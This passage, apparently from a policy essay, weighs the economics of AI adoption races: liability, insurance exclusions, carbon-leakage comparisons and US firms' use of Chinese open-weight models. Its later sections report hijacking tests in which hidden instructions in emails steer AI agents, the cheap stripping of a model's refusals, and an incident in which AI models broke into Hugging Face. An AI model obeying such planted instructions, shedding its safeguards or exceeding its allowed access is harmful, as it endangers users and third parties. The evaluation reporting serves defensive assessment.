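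*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain an agreement to go slowly. The two results are compatible because information about a rival helps when firms are trying to keep an agreement and want to check for cheating, but hurts when there is no agreement and each firm just wants to know how many corners it must cut.

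The race between adopters is milder than in these models. Several insurers can prosper at once, and an insurer that wrongly refuses claims mostly hurts its own customers and reputation. The models fit better where adopters share the damage, as banks would if their AI trading agents crashed a market they all trade in.

People's choices are also less calculated than the models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 people for a game in which each player repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved the player forward one and a half steps instead of one, but it also raised the player's chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

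An earlier race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), helps interpret those numbers. If reckless players are 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, two careful players earn more per round than two reckless ones once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 percent. But against a mix of careful and reckless rivals, caution earns more only when that risk exceeds 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would gain if all were careful, yet recklessness spreads. The experiment's rules differed slightly, but by this reasoning its 60 percent group faced that dilemma, while its 90 percent group should have played safe.

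The two groups chose the unsafe option about equally often. The other player's previous choice mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so the patterns need confirmation, and executives advised by lawyers may behave differently from paid volunteers. If the results hold for firms, a market leader that visibly goes slowly may make its rivals less likely to take risks, and heavier penalties may reduce risk-taking less than the payoff table implies.

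#### Making carelessness expensive

Liability works like the fine in the table, except that injured customers collect the money. An insurer gains $2 million a year by adopting AI quickly. If doing so brings a 10 percent chance of a serious failure each year, going slowly is more profitable only if the insurer expects to pay more than $20 million in damages for that failure. If only one victim in four claims compensation, the damages for each claim have to be four times as high to have the same effect.

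Tavis expects courts and customers to hold the company responsible: "To say the vendor did it is not going to work." A Canadian tribunal took that view in 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It lost but had to pay only about 800 Canadian dollars, and a penalty that small is unlikely to slow a rollout much.

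Medicine provides better evidence that liability changes behaviour. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, studied US soldiers, who could not sue for malpractice when treated at military hospitals. Patients who couldn't sue received about 5 percent less intensive hospital care than those who could, but the extra care given under the threat of a lawsuit had no measurable effect on health. Liability might similarly lead a benefits contractor to add paperwork rather than checks that find errors.

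Insurance can undo the effect of liability, because a firm whose insurer pays the damages has little reason to slow down. Some insurers are now withdrawing coverage for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, began offering insurers clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Monoculture worries insurers because a fault shared by many firms, such as a bad model update, could lead to thousands of claims on the same day.

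If an insurer excludes AI losses, the adopter has to pay for failures itself. That should restrain a large firm with assets to lose, but a small firm that couldn't pay anyway may ignore it. Insurers could do more by covering AI on conditions, such as a staged rollout, a tested rollback or compliance with parts of the six cyber agencies' guidance on AI agents. Nobody has yet measured whether exclusions or conditions slow AI adoption. Experience with cyber insurance isn't encouraging, since RUSI, a British security think tank, concluded in 2021 that it had done less to improve companies' security than policymakers had hoped.

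#### When the rival fails first

A careful firm may also win customers when a faster rival fails. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which competitors share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe competitor may be found out in any round and earn nothing. If the unsafe firm is 1.5 times as fast, it gets 60 percent of the market in rounds when it is not caught, and the careful firm gets 40 percent. If the careful firm takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught, it earns more on average than its rival once the chance of that exceeds one in six, before counting the cost of its precautions.

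General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, a little over a year after California suspended Cruise's permits, while Waymo expanded to more cities. Waymo had started earlier and had a richer parent, so caution was at most part of the reason for its success. Waymo also had to follow the stricter reporting rules that came afterward. A failure can damage a whole industry when customers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, so an insurer that adopts AI slowly would gain more from a rival's scandal if it had already published its error rates.

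### Countries with adoption targets

The Chinese and US governments are both trying to speed up adoption. In August 2025 China's State Council set targets for its "AI Plus" programme, under which the penetration rate of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Going from 70 to 90 percent in three years implies a growth constant of about 0.45 on the S-curve, close to the 0.5 of US firms. But adoption among US firms is at a lower level, and at their recent speed they would reach 70 percent only around the autumn of 2030. The comparison is loose, because the Chinese plan doesn't define penetration as the US Census does, and officials with a target to meet can count trivial uses.

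*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the Trump administration in July 2025, said that slow adoption in large, established organisations, rather than a shortage of models, was holding back AI's benefits. It called for a "try-first" culture across American industry. In January 2026 the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, told its AI office to make new models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. The department's strategy memo said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

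China adopted its targets when the United States had no general limit on AI adoption, and it would presumably pursue them if there were one. In that case s is close to zero, because an American limit would lower risk in America and leave risk in China unchanged. The United States might lose economic or military advantage. People often cite the Chinese targets as a reason American limits would backfire, but this confuses losing advantage with moving risk to China. The lost advantage would matter, and for a weapons system it could be decisive, but it has little to do with how fast a benefits agency automates disability claims.

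*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that countries racing to build AI as capable as people are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. Adoption targets may have a similar effect, since each government can point to the other's to justify its own.

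#### A comparison with carbon pricing

Economists have studied leakage for decades in climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can push factories and their emissions into another. They define the leakage rate as the extra tonnes emitted abroad for each tonne cut at home. This corresponds to s·k rather than s because it measures emissions, so production that moves to a dirtier factory already counts for more. A rate above 100 percent means the policy increases total emissions.

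In a 2014 review of 25 modelling studies, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found typical carbon leakage rates of 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent. One well-known outlier, a 2005 model by Mustafa Babiker, produced rates as high as 130 percent under some assumptions about how heavy industry competes. Studies of what actually happened have usually found less leakage than the models predict. Helene Naegele and Aleksander Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that Europe's emissions trading system had caused leakage in manufacturing. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) did find leakage. Countries with commitments under the Kyoto climate treaty went on to import goods containing about 8 percent more carbon from countries without them.

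There are good reasons to doubt that limits on AI would backfire as rarely as carbon pricing, which seems to have pushed few emissions elsewhere. Moving a cement works costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while a programmer can switch models in an afternoon. Europe's carbon price was also low for much of the period that researchers have studied, and the most exposed factories received free permits. Few therefore had much reason to leave, whereas a tight cap on AI use would put far more pressure on firms.

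In other ways, leakage should be less of a problem for limits on AI than for limits on carbon. A bad benefits system harms claimants in the country that runs it, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted. An Ohio agency's caseload also stays in Ohio, even if agencies in every other country automate theirs. Work that firms can buy from anywhere, such as coding and customer support, is more likely to move to places without limits.

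Climate economists also propose reducing leakage by charging importers for the carbon in their goods. In the studies that Branger and Quirion reviewed, this cut average leakage from 14 to 6 percent. The equivalent for AI is a rule that applies wherever customers use a service, even if the supplier is based elsewhere. The EU's AI Act already covers suppliers outside Europe when people in the EU use their systems' output.

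### Open-weight models as a way round

American companies can already get a foreign substitute without going abroad. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical values a model learns in training, so anyone can download, change and run the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating how US firms use Chinese open-weight models, and published the results in November.

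Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a model from China's Moonshot AI, a fact that became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

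These firms chose Chinese models because the models were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, not because of any limit, so the investigation doesn't measure leakage. It does show how easily a limit on American suppliers could push firms to Chinese ones. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system might take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A firm could presumably switch to Chinese models just as fast. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them, so regulators might not notice such a switch.

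Sometimes the substitute even makes people safer. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a Chinese open-source model offered a way to defend against it, as Sherman (2026) describes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*.

A limit that covers only the newest American models soon loses its effect, because a firm or an attacker shut out of one may be able to download something similar after about half a year. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI, found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. On hacking tasks it matched one from February, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result on its narrower tests. By September the same developer had a model that could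 build complete attacks at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier, according to a US company's tests cited by the House committees.

#### How much riskier the substitutes are

The best measurements of k come from tests of hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. If k were 12 for a firm's whole use of AI, a limit would increase risk once more than 8 percent of that use moved to DeepSeek.

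That would be a pessimistic reading even of those results, because a model that only summarises support calls can't send phishing emails even if an attacker hijacks it. The number is also out of date. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded. An automated system that tailored attacks to the model needed more attempts to succeed than it did against other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American ones. The difference between suppliers seems to have shrunk a great deal within a year, at least for the best Chinese model.

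Misuse is a separate risk, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the House committees, testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the newest Chinese model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. A limit that pushed ordinary firms towards such models could bring the developers more users and income, and so help pay for the next version, even though the firms themselves wouldn't become attackers.

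#### Using purchasing power

Like employers, the committees mainly recommend providing an approved alternative and putting a condition on access. They want a national effort to build American open-weight models, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote the adoption of such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures might reduce k without slowing anyone down. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and introduce an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

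The list would help with every kind of pace limit. A benefits agency that has tested one model can't tell whether its contractor has replaced that model unless the contractor has to disclose what it runs. With that information, the agency could write its stage gates into the contract, and every bidder would have to follow the same pace.

Government purchasing rules can also change what private firms do. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) found that when Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, private developers in those cities adopted the standard more often, partly because local architects and builders had learned how to meet it. A contractor that has built logging and rollback into an AI system for one agency might offer them to its other customers.

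But a buyer can use the same power to speed up adoption, as the Defense Department did when it made fast delivery of new models a leading purchasing criterion. Purchasing conditions also work less well once a product has spread. Congress heard warnings about Huawei's telecoms equipment in 2012, yet small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, expects companies to keep ignoring security in favour of a lower price (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A firm like Airbnb, which doesn't depend on federal contracts, could still do so under the committees' proposals.
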